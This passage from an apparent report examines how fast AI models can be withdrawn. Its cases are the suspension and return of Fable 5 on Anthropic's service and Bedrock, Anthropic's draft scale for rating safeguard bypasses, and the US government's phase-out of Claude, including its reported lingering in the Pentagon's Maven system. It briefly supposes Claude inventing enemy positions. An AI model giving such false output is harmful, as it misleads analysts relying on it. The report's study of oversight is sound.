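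Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, and the company promised to restore it on the partner clouds "as quickly as possible". Classmethod, a Japanese reseller of Anthropic's products, tested the model on Bedrock at 2:50 a.m. Eastern time that day, hours after the government had lifted the controls. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reports that a request through the US route worked but three attempts through the global route failed. Bedrock's second endpoint, bedrock-mantle, returned an error indicating that the model did not exist. The second endpoint was working by 5 July, according to Classmethod's *I Found That Claude Fable 5 Can Now Be Called via Bedrock* (2026).

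Classmethod also found that AWS had changed the regions offering Fable 5. In June they were Northern Virginia and Stockholm. On 1 July AWS listed the model as active in Northern Virginia, Ohio, Oregon, Ireland and Tokyo, but no longer in Stockholm. AWS therefore seems to have installed new copies as well as reopening access to old ones. The list does not prove that each region held a working copy, and a request from Tokyo failed. But if the list is accurate, AWS would have more copies to stop if Anthropic asked again.

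Amazon confirmed that the model was back on its cloud but did not say when it returned. *Fable's Return and Fallout* says only that access through AWS, Google Cloud and Foundry followed "soon after" 1 July.

Anthropic has since begun to draft rules with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners for judging how serious a bypass is. Its proposal scores each bypass on four questions:

- How much does it add to what an attacker could do with existing tools?
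- For how many kinds of attack does it work?
- How much effort does it take to use?
- How easily could someone else find it?

For the most severe cases, Anthropic promises to start putting preliminary protections in place as soon as it has confirmed the severity. An agreed severity scale could save time, because three of the companies drafting it also sell Claude on their clouds and would have less reason to dispute Anthropic's judgement in an emergency. But the proposal sets no deadline in hours and does not commit hosts to stopping a model. The promise also applies only once the severity is confirmed, and in June Anthropic and the government disagreed about how severe the bypass was.

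### Ordinary retirements

Most models leave a service through a planned retirement, which is much slower. On 28 May 2026, for example, Google Cloud advised users of two preview image models to switch to the finished versions before 17 July, giving them 50 days. Google both develops and hosts those models, so it did not need anyone else's agreement.

Companies choose these periods to give customers time to rewrite and test their software, so the periods are weak evidence of how fast a host could act. There is no well-documented case of a developer discovering a serious flaw and asking a reluctant host to stop running a popular model, which would be the most useful comparison.

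### The federal phase-out of Claude

Customers sometimes initiate a removal themselves, as the US government did with Claude. President Trump told agencies on 27 February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology. Some civilian agencies cut off access the same day, and the Treasury did so within about a week.

An agency can move this quickly when its staff use a model through an online service, because an administrator can close the account, block the web address or remove Claude from a menu of models. The agency never had the model's weights, so it has no files to find and delete. Employees can still do most of their work, perhaps with a competitor's model.

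Access can return just as easily. A court blocked Trump's directive after 27 days. An agency that has only blocked an account can unblock it in an afternoon, although the agency may need a new contract first.

The Pentagon's instructions of 5 March gave its staff much longer, 180 days, with a deadline of 1 September. In late September, at least 200 days after the instructions and about three weeks after the deadline, the BBC's sources said that Claude was still in Maven, the Palantir system that the military uses to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets.

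The BBC's report relies on its sources' word, so it is weaker evidence than the sworn declarations in Anthropic's lawsuits. Even if the report is right, it gives only a minimum time for the removal from Maven, which was unfinished.

The table puts the intervals together. The times for Anthropic and AWS assume that IsDown uses Coordinated Universal Time.

| Case | Starting point | What had happened | Time elapsed |
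|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 on Anthropic's own service | Directive of 12 June | Anthropic had posted its suspension notice | About 3.5 hours |
| Fable 5 on Bedrock | Directive of 12 June | AWS had posted its notice | About 4 hours |
| Fable 5 in GitHub Copilot | Directive of 12 June | GitHub had suspended the model | Same day |
| Fable 5 on Foundry and Google Cloud | Directive of 12 June | Access had ended by 30 June | No exact time published |
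| Claude at some civilian agencies | President's order of 27 February | The agencies had cut off access | Same day |
| Claude at the Treasury | President's order of 27 February | The Treasury had cut off access | About a week |
| Claude in the Pentagon's Maven system | Instructions of 5 March | Claude was reportedly still in use | At least 200 days |

### Why an embedded model takes longer to remove

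Engineers can often connect software to a different model quickly. Adapting the software and its users takes most of the time, so Microsoft gives customers weeks to test a replacement model that it can connect within half an hour.

Suppose an analyst asks a system like Maven to summarise a hundred intelligence reports and list every mention of a certain vehicle. Palantir's engineers may have spent months adjusting the instructions sent with each request so that Claude returns the list in a form the rest of the software can read. Given the same instructions, another model might leave out the dates or put two vehicles on one line. The engineers would have to find and correct such differences.

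The analysts have also learned the old model's weaknesses. They may know that Claude tends to miss vehicles when a report uses slang, and check those reports by hand. A new model might handle slang well but confuse two similar place names, and the analysts would need time to notice. Until then, they could make more mistakes than they did with the old model, even if the new one is better overall.

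On a classified network, a replacement model also needs its own tests and approval. If the department met its 30-day target for installing new models, these steps would take up a small part of the 180 days it allowed for removing Claude, and most of the time would be for other work surrounding the model. But there is no public evidence that the department meets this target on classified networks.

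### How much of the delay was a choice

The 180-day period shows how long the department was willing to wait, which may be much longer than it needed. Officials apparently did not think their existing copy was giving dangerously wrong answers, so they had little reason to disrupt operations to remove it faster.

The lawsuits gave them another reason to wait. Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in the California case five days before the deadline, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation behind the removal order more than three weeks after the deadline. A manager facing months of work to replace Claude could reasonably have wondered all summer whether a court would make that work unnecessary. No public evidence shows that anyone delayed for this reason, but the possibility makes the Maven figure a poor guide to how long such a removal has to take.

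The figures for Fable 5 and Maven also measure different tasks. AWS only had to stop answering requests for Fable 5, and its customers had to manage without the model. The Pentagon was trying to remove Claude while keeping Maven useful. If Claude had started inventing enemy positions, officials could have disconnected it from Maven that day and had analysts read the reports themselves until a replacement was ready. The analysis would have been slower, and the analysts might have missed threats.

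An emergency stop at a civilian company could be just as disruptive. Few customers could have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days, and the other Claude models stayed available throughout. But a hospital that had used the same model for two years might have no tested substitute. AWS could still cut off the hospital's access within hours, but the hospital might need months to rebuild what it had lost.

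In both main cases, a government wanted the model withdrawn. Anthropic disagreed with the order against Fable 5 but obeyed it, and it offered to help the Pentagon replace Claude. No developer is publicly known to have tried to recall a copy from a classified network while the agency wanted to keep it. If one has, both sides would have had good reasons to keep the dispute secret.
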